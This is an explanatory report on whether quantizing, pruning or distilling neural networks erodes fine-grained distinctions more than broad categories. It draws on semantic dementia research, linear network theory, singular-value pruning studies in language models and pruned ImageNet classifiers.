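# Does model compression erase fine distinctions while keeping coarse categories?

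## What compression changes, and what the question asks

Model compression reduces the memory or computation a trained neural network needs while keeping as much of its performance as possible. A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights and write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Jokar (2026) points out in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that the computer must read the weights from memory again for every token, so time and energy both rise with the number of bytes. Smaller files therefore give faster answers and let a model fit on a laptop.

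Compression causes some loss of accuracy, and the loss may be uneven. A compressed model might still classify a robin as a bird but mistake it for a canary, or it might get both the species and the category wrong. Which happens depends partly on how compression changes the weights.

### Quantization

The model before compression, the full-precision model, usually stores each weight in 16 bits. Quantization stores it in fewer by rounding it to one of a small set of allowed values. The simplest procedure is round-to-nearest. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, apply it to activations, the signals that pass between a network's layers, and it works the same way on weights. For a group of weights *w* and a budget of *b* bits:

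$$q_{\max} = 2^{b-1}-1, \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{q_{\max}}, \qquad \text{code} = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \times \text{code}$$

The step size *s* is the distance between neighbouring allowed values. The file holds one step size for the group and a short whole-number code for each weight, and the computer multiplies the two to get an approximate weight back. At 4 bits the codes run from −7 to 7. At 2 bits only −1, 0 and 1 remain. Take five weights whose largest is 0.70, which gives a step of 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70 at 2 bits:

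| Original weight | 4-bit code | Value at 4 bits | 2-bit code | Value at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.41 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.38 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.56 | −6 | −0.60 | −1 | −0.70 |

At 4 bits, the two close weights, 0.41 and 0.38, become equal, and their difference can't be recovered from the file. At 2 bits, they also merge with 0.70, and the smallest weight rounds to zero. The file then preserves roughly the sign of each weight and whether it was large.

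The weights in that table keep coarse information and lose fine information, but it does not follow that the model's answers do the same. No single weight stands for "robin"; a layer adds up thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel. Rounding can also move close values further apart. For example, 0.44 and 0.46 would become 0.40 and 0.50. Only experiments can settle whether losing detail in the weights means losing detail in the answers.

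Formats used in practice keep the rounding step small by giving each small group of weights its own step. The basic formats in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, use blocks of 32 weights (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). Kurt also gives the standard approximation that each bit removed multiplies the expected squared rounding error by about four. A single extreme weight increases the error across its block because it sets the step for the whole block. If the example had included a weight of 2.80, the 4-bit step would have been 0.40, and −0.12 would have been rounded to zero even at 4 bits. Much of the research that Jokar surveys is about how to spread out such outliers before rounding.

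### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes parts of the network outright. The most intuitive form, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights and then trains the network a little further to recover accuracy. Further training takes a lot of compute for a large language model, so researchers often use one-shot methods instead. One of these, Wanda, scores each weight by its size times the strength of the signal it multiplies; another, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. Scattered zeros save little time on existing hardware, so a common compromise is the 2:4 pattern, which zeroes two of every four consecutive weights and which graphics processors can exploit. Applied by size to the first four weights in the table, it would keep 0.70 and 0.41 and delete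 0.38 and −0.12. Rounding merged 0.41 and 0.38, but this pruning would keep one and zero the other, so there is no reason to assume that pruning and quantization do the same kind of harm. The coarsest form, structured pruning, removes whole neurons, attention heads (the units that relate one token to another) or layers, and *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) notes that this speeds a model up without special hardware.

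Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns from all of the teacher's probabilities, not only its top answer. Given a picture of a robin, for example, the teacher might assign 90 per cent to "robin" and most of the remainder to other birds. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of the main compression methods, notes that some distillation methods also match the teacher's internal signals, and that the training text often comes from the teacher. When training a student from scratch would take too much compute, developers prune the original model and train the pruned version to match the unpruned one. Distillation does no rounding, and what the student loses depends on its size and on what its training examples covered.

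### What people run in 2026

According to Jokar, quantization after training is the default way to deploy models efficiently. Several leading developers now release their models already in 4-bit form. OpenAI did this for most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking with the rounding in place so that the model could adapt to it, and DeepSeek has also released a 4-bit model. All three kept the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision.

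People who run models at home mostly get a 4-bit file by default. According to the documentation of Hugging Face, a public library of models, Ollama, a popular program for running them, uses the 4-bit format Q4_K_M whenever a model's page offers it. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) counted more than 200,000 model files on Hugging Face in GGUF, the file type that llama.cpp and Ollama read, and tested the vocabulary of several default downloads. The format does well on ordinary benchmarks. When Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, the file shrank by 69 per cent, from about 15 GiB to under 5, while the average over five benchmarks went from 69.5 to 69.2. The smallest 3-bit file averaged 65.5. Model size matters too. In an evaluation by Song and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues, a model with 14 billion weights still solved 89 per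 cent of a set of school arithmetic problems after going from a 5-bit to a 3-bit format, while one with 1.5 billion fell from 59.1 to 46.5 per cent.

Pruning is much less common in everyday use. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) reports that modern processors widely support the 2:4 pattern, but that it remains difficult to adopt because it reduces accuracy. Applying it to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B lowered the average score on four demanding benchmarks from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT and to 19.0 with Wanda. Results from heavily pruned networks still help show how knowledge breaks down, but they describe few models in regular use.

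### The hypothesis

The claim under test is that compression lowers accuracy more at the fine level than at the coarse level on the same items. We call this pattern abstraction drift. The natural measure is retention, the compressed model's score divided by the full-precision model's score.

Suppose a full-precision model looks at 100 animal pictures, names the species correctly in 80 and gives an answer from the right category (bird, fish, mammal) in 96. After compression, it gets the species right in 40 and the category right in 90. It keeps 50 per cent of its species score and 94 per cent of its category score, so the hypothesis holds. If it had instead scored 40 for species and 48 for categories, it would have kept 50 per cent of both scores. The model would have become worse at both levels, with most of its new mistakes falling outside the right category. Scores of 72 for species and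 76 for categories would count against the hypothesis, because the model would have kept 90 per cent of its species score but only 79 per cent of its category score.

The hypothesis also predicts that most wrong answers will be sibling errors, which are wrong but specific answers from the right category, such as "canary" for a robin.

Two features of the scoring raise coarse accuracy relative to fine accuracy. A correct "robin" also counts as a correct "bird", so coarse accuracy cannot fall below fine accuracy when both come from one answer. Guesses are also more likely to be right when there are fewer categories. If 60 of the 100 pictures show birds, a model that can no longer tell the animals apart still scores 60% by answering "bird" every time. A fair test has to account for this guessing floor. It also has to use the same pictures for both levels, because otherwise the coarse questions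 may just be about easier animals.

### Fineness, rarity, difficulty and format

A distinction is fine when the right answer has a lot in common with the wrong ones. An item is rare when it seldom appears in the model's training data. Fine distinctions often involve rare items, since specific names are less common than general ones. Left and right are an exception, because they belong to one narrow category and differ in a single respect, but are among the most common words in the language. If fineness makes knowledge fragile, a compressed model should confuse left with right well before it confuses left with green. If rarity is the cause, the model should still tell left from right but make errors about items like the coelacanth, perhaps even on the coarse question of whether it is a fish.

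Difficulty for the full-precision model is a third candidate. If a model gives the right answer 51 per cent of the probability and its rival 49, a slight disturbance is enough to change its answer, whatever the question is about. Fine questions tend to be close calls, but coarse ones can be too, such as whether coral is an animal or a plant. Researchers have used both rarity and difficulty to predict what compression will destroy. Singh and colleagues rank words by their frequency in ordinary text, and contrast this with earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found larger losses where the full-precision model was already less accurate. Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked whether three other models also answered a question correctly. Quantization was six to eight times as likely to erase a fact that all three missed as one that all three got right. But a fact that other models miss may be rare,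 hard or both, and the comparison contains no coarse version of the same question. Random noise of the same size removed the same sort of fact, which suggests that these answers were already fragile and that the damage is not specific to rounding.

A multiple-choice question can completely hide the loss of a fine distinction if the wrong options come from other categories. A model can choose ibuprofen over amoxicillin, insulin and warfarin for a headache just by knowing that ibuprofen is a painkiller. Choosing it as the anti-inflammatory from a list of ibuprofen, paracetamol, codeine and tramadol requires a finer distinction, because all four are painkillers.

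The best-known finding that seems to count against the hypothesis comes from Von Rad and colleagues, who concluded that compression largely preserves factual knowledge while reasoning suffers. Their knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and they suspect this format is why scores fell less on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, than on the mathematics tests. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with open answers, dropped from 76.8 to 19.5. The GPQA-Diamond score dropped from 33.3 to 23.3, so the model appeared to keep 70 per cent of its performance. But each GPQA question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25, and the pruned model did no better than that. Guessing does not explain all their results, since 4-bit versions of the model kept over 99 per cent of its score on the knowledge tests, far above what guessing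 would earn. However, those tests did not grade each item at both a coarse and a fine level, so they leave the hypothesis open.

### Perplexity

Most papers on compression report a different kind of number first. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts running text, often a collection of Wikipedia articles known as WikiText-2. The model reads the text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity averages the logarithms of those probabilities over all *N* tokens and converts the result back:

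$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.32 for Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, 7.56 at Q4_K_M and 8.96 in the smallest 3-bit file.

Perplexity is popular because it needs no questions or answer key, works on any text, and uses every token, so it picks up changes too small to alter an answer. It is also a decent guide to which of two compressed models is worse. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared pairs of settings within the same model, and in 33 of 34 pairs the one with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more on factual questions asked without reference material. Perplexity is a poorer guide to the size of the damage. On three of their models it rose by 6 to 16 per cent, while accuracy on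 TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell by 10 to 17 per cent. Equal perplexity does not guarantee equal ability either. Three of Kurt's 5-bit files had a perplexity of 7.43, yet their results on GSM8K ranged from 75.7 to 79.1.

Averaging accounts for much of this. If one token in every hundred were a specific name, and compression cut the probability of each name to a tenth of its original value without changing any other predictions, perplexity would rise by about 2.3 per cent, from 7.32 to 7.49. That is less than the rise Kurt measured for the format people download by default, so a severe loss of names could produce a change in perplexity that most users would accept. Perplexity also depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. If that token is "robin" and its probability falls, perplexity rises by the same amount whether the model now gives more probability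 to "canary" or "lorry".

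## A simple network that forgets like a patient with semantic dementia

The best theoretical reason to expect abstraction drift comes from research on semantic dementia, a brain disease in which the front of the temporal lobes gradually wastes away. Patients lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are, while their grammar, perception and memory for recent events hold up fairly well. They consistently confuse items within a category before they confuse the categories.

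Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed one patient, JL, for two years. At the start, JL was just within the normal range when listing animals or household items, but could name almost no breeds of dog or musical instruments. JL could still sort pictures into living things and manmade objects long after the ability to sort animals by size or ferocity had declined. At one stage JL called every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse, replacing unusual animals with typical ones. The hypothesis predicts that a compressed model will make sibling errors like these. Of JL's errors that crossed categories, none crossed the line between living and manmade things in the first session, but almost half did by the fourth.

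Dogs and horses are also more familiar than most animals, so JL's errors could reflect rarity as much as fineness. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, tested the two effects separately. Fourteen patients with semantic dementia sorted photographs into animals, plants and manmade objects. On another day they sorted the same photographs more finely, for example dividing the animals into land, water and air creatures. Both tasks offered three choices, so guessing would produce the same score on each. The patients did worse on the finer task. On the items chosen to test familiarity, how familiar an item was made no difference in either task. Familiarity did matter when patients had to name a picture or pick out a named item from among its close relatives. In these patients, then, fineness had an effect that rarity didn't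 explain, and rarity added to it when the distinction was very fine.

The patients also did worse on atypical items. With a few ambiguous animals such as penguins excluded, they put 91 per cent of the more typical items in the right narrow category but only 64 per cent of the atypical ones. Healthy people got 98 per cent of the atypical items right.

The proposed explanation is that the brain has to reproduce its pattern of activity for robins quite exactly to recall what is specific to robins. A slightly distorted pattern may be closer to the pattern for a canary while still being far from the pattern for a fish. If an artificial network arranges its knowledge in a similar way, damaging it should have similar effects.

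### Damage with and without retraining

Jarvis, Klar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia*, tested this on a very simple network. One set of weights turns an object into activity in a layer of hidden neurons, and a second set turns that activity into a score for each property the object might have. The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. Its training data form a hierarchy in which closely related objects share more properties.

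After training, the researchers deleted hidden neurons step by step until none remained. In one version they only deleted neurons, and in another they also retrained the network for 200 passes through the data after each deletion. They repeated both versions with a simple nonlinearity in the hidden layer. The table gives the error at the broadest and finest levels of the hierarchy, as a percentage of the error of a network that has learned nothing.

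| Network | Treatment | Error at the broadest level | Error at the finest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Deletion only | 58.25 | 79.88 |
| Linear | Deletion and retraining | 0 | 62.50 |
| Nonlinear hidden layer | Deletion only | 51.50 | 84.50 |
| Nonlinear hidden layer | Deletion and retraining | 2.75 | 62.50 |

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that deletion alone destroys all levels at once. The fine knowledge suffers somewhat more, but more than half of the broad knowledge is lost too. With retraining, the broad knowledge is intact or nearly intact, while most of the fine knowledge is still missing. As the deletions continued, the retrained network first confused objects within a category and later confused the categories themselves. It also made errors like JL's with cats and dogs. When some objects appeared twice as often during retraining, the network assigned their properties to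 similar but rarer objects.

Each hidden neuron normally carries a share of every distinction, so deleting a tenth of the neurons weakens all the distinctions by roughly a tenth. Retraining changes this by reorganising the neurons that are left. If there are too few to hold every distinction, the network minimises its total error by keeping the ones that account for most of the data, which tend to be the broad ones.

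This matters for compression because only some methods include retraining. Distillation into a smaller student and structured pruning followed by further training both resemble the retrained network. Rounding a finished model, which is how most people get their 4-bit files, resembles the network that was damaged but not retrained. On this evidence, abstraction drift should be clearest in small students and in pruned and retrained models.

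An older simulation suggests that drift may not always require retraining. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) deleted a growing share of the weights in a nonlinear network, without retraining it, and used the results to explain the naming errors of 15 patients. Their network gave a name only if one of its name units was more than half active. Jarvis and colleagues avoided such output thresholds, and they limit their conclusion to networks without them. A language model also has to choose one token, so a small shift in its scores can turn "robin" into "canary". The linear result therefore doesn't rule out drift in a model that has only been rounded.

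### Why broad distinctions are stronger

The mathematics behind the simulation comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They start from a table *Y* of which items have which properties and split it into components, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$Y = \sum_{\alpha} s_\alpha\, \mathbf{u}^{\alpha} \mathbf{v}^{\alpha T}$$

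Each component links a pattern across the items, **v**, to a pattern across the properties, **u**. For example, one component might distinguish birds from fish and link that distinction to wings and fins. The component's strength, or singular value, *s*, reflects how much of the table it explains. Saxe and colleagues showed that when data form a regular hierarchy, broader distinctions have larger singular values.

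Broad distinctions are also the first that the network learns. Starting from tiny random weights of strength ε, a component takes a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

to reach nearly full strength, where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Doubling the strength roughly halves the time. Children's concepts develop in this order as well, and McClelland, Rogers and colleagues, in *Semantic Cognition*, draw the parallel with semantic dementia, in which concepts lose their differentiation again.

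A table with four animals is small enough to work out by hand. All four can move, the two birds have wings, the two fish have fins, and each animal has one property that the others lack. Saxe and colleagues used the same pattern of ones and zeros for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose.

| Property | Canary | Robin | Salmon | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
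| Fins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red breast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink flesh | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speckled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting the properties that each pair of animals has in common gives an item-by-item matrix:

$$Y^TY = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each animal has three properties and shares two with its closest relative and one with each animal in the other pair. Each component corresponds to a pattern that the matrix of these counts scales without changing its direction, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue. The pattern for what all the animals have in common, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an eigenvalue of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern that separates birds from fish, (1, 1, −1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns that separate canary from robin, (1, −1, 0, 0), and salmon from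 trout, (0, 0, 1, −1), each have an eigenvalue of 3 − 2 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these eigenvalues, which are 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

Now suppose the network has room for only two components. The best it can do is keep the two strongest, and the effect is to replace each animal with the average of its pair:

| Property | Canary and robin | Salmon and trout |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 1 |
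| Wings | 1 | 0 |
| Fins | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red breast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pink flesh | 0 | 0.5 |
| Speckled | 0 | 0.5 |

Birds and fish still differ as much as before in their wings and fins, but the network now gives the same output for the canary and the robin, half yellow and half red-breasted. If only one component is left, it gives the same output for all four animals, with half-strength wings and half-strength fins. This abstraction drift follows from the arithmetic of the table.

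### Rounding as noise

Some compression methods remove components. Shortening image embeddings, which drops part of the list of numbers describing a picture, is a close practical counterpart. Quantization instead keeps every component and adds a small error to each weight. These errors are mostly unrelated to what the weights encode, so they spread roughly evenly over the strong and weak components. A distinction survives if its component is strong compared with the error. In the example, the same amount of noise is 1.73 times as large relative to the difference between canaries and robins as it is relative to the difference between birds and fish.

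What this does to answers depends on the amount of noise. Suppose that random error (normally distributed) affects each of the canary's seven properties, and that the network picks the animal whose original list fits the result best. The canary differs from the robin in two properties and from the salmon in four, so the robin is the likelier mistake:

| Standard deviation of the error | Fits robin better than canary | Fits salmon better than canary |
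|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 24% | 16% |

At the lowest noise level, the network is about 70 times as likely to confuse the target with the robin as with the salmon, but at the highest it is only 1.5 times as likely. Mild compression should therefore cause few errors, nearly all of them sibling errors, while heavy compression should scatter errors across categories. As the disease advanced, JL's naming changed in the same way. This order of errors should carry over to a real model if rounding behaves like random noise, but the percentages wouldn't, because a real model's rounding errors pass through many layers and partly cancel. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that noise of matched size removed the same sort of fact, which is some evidence that rounding does behave like random noise.

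Saxe and colleagues derive a related condition for whether a network can learn a category from noisy data at all. Take a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, in a world of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. If the category's items have its properties with probability *p*, and everything else occurs with a background probability *q*, the coherence of the category is

$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

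The network learns nothing about the category unless *C* is greater than 1. When the first fraction equals 1, a group of 40 items sharing 40 properties, out of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, has a *C* of about 1.26, which is above the threshold. A narrower category is at a disadvantage because it has fewer items, but it can compensate if those items share more properties or share them more consistently. With the first fraction still at 1, a group of 20 items would have to share at least 64 properties.

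### When the fine distinction is the stronger one

Frequency can reverse the order in which distinctions are lost. Suppose the canary and the robin appear in training five times as often as the salmon and the trout. Because the network minimises its average error, errors on the birds then count five times as much. The eigenvalue for canary against robin rises from 1 to 5, while the eigenvalue for the component that mainly separates birds from fish rises only from 3 to about 4. With room for two components, the network would keep canary against robin and lose most of the difference between birds and fish. Its output for the salmon would resemble a weak version of a bird, with wings at a strength of 0.46 and fins at 0.04. The order reverses once the birds are more than four times as frequent as the fish.

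Much larger differences in frequency are normal in ordinary text. The theory therefore predicts that compression will spare what explains a lot of the training data. This is often broad knowledge, but it can also be a fine distinction between common things, such as left and right.

Saxe and colleagues also describe hierarchies in which a finer level is stronger than a coarser one, even though all the items are equally frequent. This happens when items in neighbouring narrow categories have opposite properties, so the contrast between the categories outweighs what they share.

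Another difficulty is that large language models are not linear. Saxe and colleagues list dementia in damaged networks among the phenomena that need more complex, nonlinear processing than their model has. A language model also has no single table of animals and properties. It spreads what it has learned over hundreds of weight matrices, and a weak component in one of them does not necessarily correspond to a fine distinction between things in the world.

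### Removing weak components from language models

The most direct check is to remove the weak components from a language model and see what it can no longer do. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) does this with a method called LASER, which splits one weight matrix in one layer into components, as above, and keeps only the strongest. They tested GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a French actress's mother tongue. The model's accuracy rose from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent, with the largest gains on facts that seldom appear in its training data. If weak components held the fine details, the model should have lost obscure facts.

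This counts against simply equating weak components with fine knowledge, but it is less of a problem for the hypothesis as a whole. Sharma and colleagues searched for the layer and the amount of removal that worked best on each task. They used a fifth of the questions for the search and measured the result on the rest. The same kind of cut in early layers did harm. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, so the model became a little worse at ordinary text while improving on these questions. The gain on CounterFact was also much smaller for Llama 2, from 35.6 to 37.6 per cent. In normal use, people compress the whole model and don't choose the cuts to improve a particular score.

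On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the weak components of the matrix, the model produced either common words again or a wrong answer of the right type (a sibling error). For these questions, the weak components carried the category and the strong ones identified the item, the opposite of what happens in the four-animal network. But these questions are a selected group, because LASER could only correct those that the strong components could answer on their own.

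A later paper, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), suggests a different reason for the improvement. It also reports that the full model often predicts a generic word where the trimmed model gives the right answer, and it links the change to inferring answers from the context. On that reading, LASER mainly removes a tendency to predict common words, and the full model already had access to the fact. Neither paper graded the same answers at both a coarse and a fine level, so neither shows whether LASER helped more with the category or with the specific answer.

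Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found in *Small Singular Values Matter* that weak components can be important. They divided the components of each matrix in Pythia, a small language model, into ten groups by strength and removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the strongest group did the most damage, but in some matrices removing the weakest group raised perplexity more than removing one from the middle.

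Their explanation points to a difference between language models and the four-animal network. The four-animal network starts with weights close to zero, so a component becomes strong only if the data build it up. In a language model, many matrices start with components of moderate strength, so training can also store information by weakening a component, and a small singular value may be a result of learning. In one of Pythia's matrix types, the weakest components came to match patterns in the data only late in training. That agrees with the order in which the linear network learns, but Staats and colleagues did not test whether those late patterns were fine distinctions.

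They also suggest how their results could fit with LASER's. They trained BERT, an older language model, to answer the yes-or-no questions in a dataset called BoolQ. Removing the weakest tenth of the components before this extra training made almost no difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. Sharma and colleagues cut their models without any extra training, which may be why they saw no such damage. Most models that people download and compress have had extra training of this kind, so their weak components may well matter. We can't tell from the BoolQ score whether BERT lost fine distinctions or coarse categories, because yes-or-no questions have no closely related answers to confuse.

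## Pruned image classifiers and the pictures they change their minds about

Image classifiers can have 90 per cent of their weights removed and lose only a few points of accuracy. *Selective Brain Damage* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that small loss is spread evenly or falls on particular classes and pictures. This experiment was the first to raise this report's question for practical networks.

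The researchers mainly tested ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 26 million weights, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Networks that start from different random weights disagree about some pictures even without compression, so the researchers trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and compared the groups. They gradually deleted the smallest weights during the first third of ImageNet training, and the networks kept learning. This resembles deletion with retraining, the condition in which broad knowledge survived best in Jarvis and colleagues' simulation.

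Hooker and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* The revision adds CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and three forms of quantization, one to 16 bits and two to 8 bits.

### Uneven losses across classes

If pruning hurt every class equally, the accuracy for each class would move by as many points as the overall accuracy. The researchers measured how far each class *c* departed from this:

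$$d_c = (\beta_t^c - \beta_t^M) - (\beta_0^c - \beta_0^M)$$

Here β^c is the accuracy on the class and β^M is the accuracy on all pictures, each averaged over the 30 networks. The subscript *t* stands for the pruned networks and 0 for the unpruned ones. At 90 per cent pruning, for example, accuracy on pictures of muzzles fell by 16.9 points and overall accuracy fell by 4.1, so *d* was −12.8. The researchers applied Welch's t-test, which checks whether the difference between two groups is large compared with the variation within them. They counted a class as affected if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5 per cent of the time.

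The table gives the ImageNet results from the first version. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network ranks the right class first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its top five. The last column gives the number of pictures for which the usual answer changed.

| Weights removed | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Classes affected | Pictures affected |
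|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | 93.25 | – | – |
| 10% | 76.66 | 93.25 | 51 | 1,694 |
| 30% | 76.46 | 93.17 | 69 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 92.86 | 145 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 92.43 | 317 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 91.10 | 582 | 5,136 |

The revised paper raises the number of affected classes at 90 per cent pruning to 637. It reports 119 affected classes for 8-bit fixed-point quantization and 58 for 16-bit numbers.

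A 5 per cent significance threshold flags about 50 classes in 1,000 by chance, and the researchers mention no correction for this. The 51 classes at 10 per cent pruning and the 58 at 16 bits are therefore close to the number expected if compression had no effect. The 119 classes at 8 bits are more than twice the chance level, and the counts at 90 per cent pruning are far above it. On CIFAR-10, at most two of the ten classes shifted at any level.

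At 90 per cent pruning, 337 of the affected classes did better than the overall change in accuracy would predict and 245 did worse, but the losses were larger. Accuracy on CD players rose by 4.7 points. The classes with the largest relative loss at each of the five pruning levels, from lightest to heaviest, were chameleon, cleaver, frying pan, tow truck and muzzle. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so if pruning mainly hurt fine distinctions, one might expect a breed to appear on that list. None does, although photographs of muzzles usually include a dog. But five extreme cases are little evidence of how the breeds did on average.

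The two accuracy columns are weak evidence for abstraction drift. At 90 per cent pruning, the networks kept 94.7 per cent of their top-1 score and 97.7 per cent of their top-5 score. About half of the net loss in top-1 accuracy comes from pictures whose correct class lost first place but stayed in the top five. Abstraction drift predicts this pattern if the other four guesses are classes similar to the correct one. But they may also be other objects in the photograph, and a more lenient score tends to fall less under any kind of damage.

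Some uneven damage is avoidable because it comes from how a network is pruned. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) examines small networks that detect intrusions into connected devices, and traces most of the damage to pruning every layer separately. The standard method for large image networks does not prune the first layer, so this finding does not overturn the ImageNet result.

### Pictures whose answer changes

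To find the individual pictures behind these shifts, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common label from 30 unpruned networks with the most common label from 30 pruned ones. If the two labels differ, the picture is a pruning identified exemplar. Suppose 17 unpruned networks classify a picture as "rock crab" and 13 as "fiddler crab", while 14 pruned networks classify it as "rock crab" and 16 as "fiddler crab". The picture is then an exemplar, whichever crab it shows, because the definition doesn't use the correct label.

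At 90 per cent pruning, about one ImageNet picture in ten was an exemplar, although accuracy had fallen by only four points. Some of the changed predictions replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake. In one CIFAR-10 example, the unpruned networks usually mistook a horse for a cat, and the networks with 30 per cent of their weights removed got it right.

Two groups of ordinary networks would also disagree about some pictures. Removing 10 per cent of the weights barely changed accuracy but still produced 1,694 exemplars, and the 16-bit networks produced 2,019. So perhaps a third or more of the 5,136 exemplars at 90 per cent pruning reflect chance differences between groups.

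Unpruned networks also did much worse on the exemplars than on other pictures, and worst on those that became exemplars at the lightest pruning. This follows partly from the definition of an exemplar. The networks' majority label changes most easily when the vote was already close, and in a close vote about half the networks or more must be wrong. We can therefore predict much of the list from difficulty alone, without assuming that pruning erases fine distinctions.

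### Fine-grained, mislabelled or crowded

The evidence that fineness matters comes from 85 volunteers at an industrial research laboratory. They answered questions about a mixture of exemplars and other ImageNet pictures without knowing which were which. The revised paper reports these proportions:

| Property of the picture | Exemplars | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Needs fine-grained classification | 43.55% | 8.90% |
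| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Shows several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |

In the first version, based on 1,230 pictures, the figures for fine-grained classification were similar, at 41 and 7 per cent. A picture needs fine-grained classification if its label is close in meaning to other classes, as a bassinet is to a cradle. The two groups differ most on this property, by a ratio of nearly five to one. Drawings, sculptures and pictures of poor quality, such as blurred ones, were no more common among exemplars than among other pictures, so the exemplars are not hard in every way.

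The properties in the other two rows could instead explain why a network changes its answer. One photograph labelled "restaurant" shows a plate of food, cropped so closely that nobody could tell where it was taken. A changed answer there has nothing to do with a lost distinction. Pictures containing several objects are more common among exemplars than pictures with any other property in the table. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one to the other has changed category, yet both answers describe the picture. A picture can also have all three properties, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of how fine a distinction is.

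The wording of the form raises another problem. Volunteers had to say whether three labels were "semantically very close to each other", and these were probably the correct label and the two majority answers. The majority answers always differ for an exemplar. For any other picture they are the same, and they usually match the correct label too, so there is nothing to compare. This may account for part of the gap between 44 and 9 per cent. If these were the three labels, the 44 per cent still shows that volunteers saw the competing answers as very close in meaning for a little under half of the exemplars.

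A trained network's confidence can't distinguish between these causes. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) gave wrong labels to a fifth of the pictures in a training set and marked another fifth as atypical. After ordinary training, the network assigned similarly low probabilities to the atypical pictures' correct labels and the mislabelled pictures' false ones. When they added flipped and cropped copies during training, the network learned the atypical pictures much faster than the mislabelled ones. A similar step could remove mislabelled pictures from a list of exemplars before anyone interprets it.

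Hooker and colleagues did not score errors by category, so their results don't show how many new mistakes stayed within the same broad category. Their published CIFAR-10 examples include some that did and one that didn't. Removing 30 per cent of the weights changed the networks' most common answer to "truck" for a picture of a car and to "cat" for a picture of a dog, so both answers stayed in the right broad category. But for a picture of a truck, the most common answer changed from "car" to "cat". ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, so researchers could score the same predictions by both specific class and broad category.

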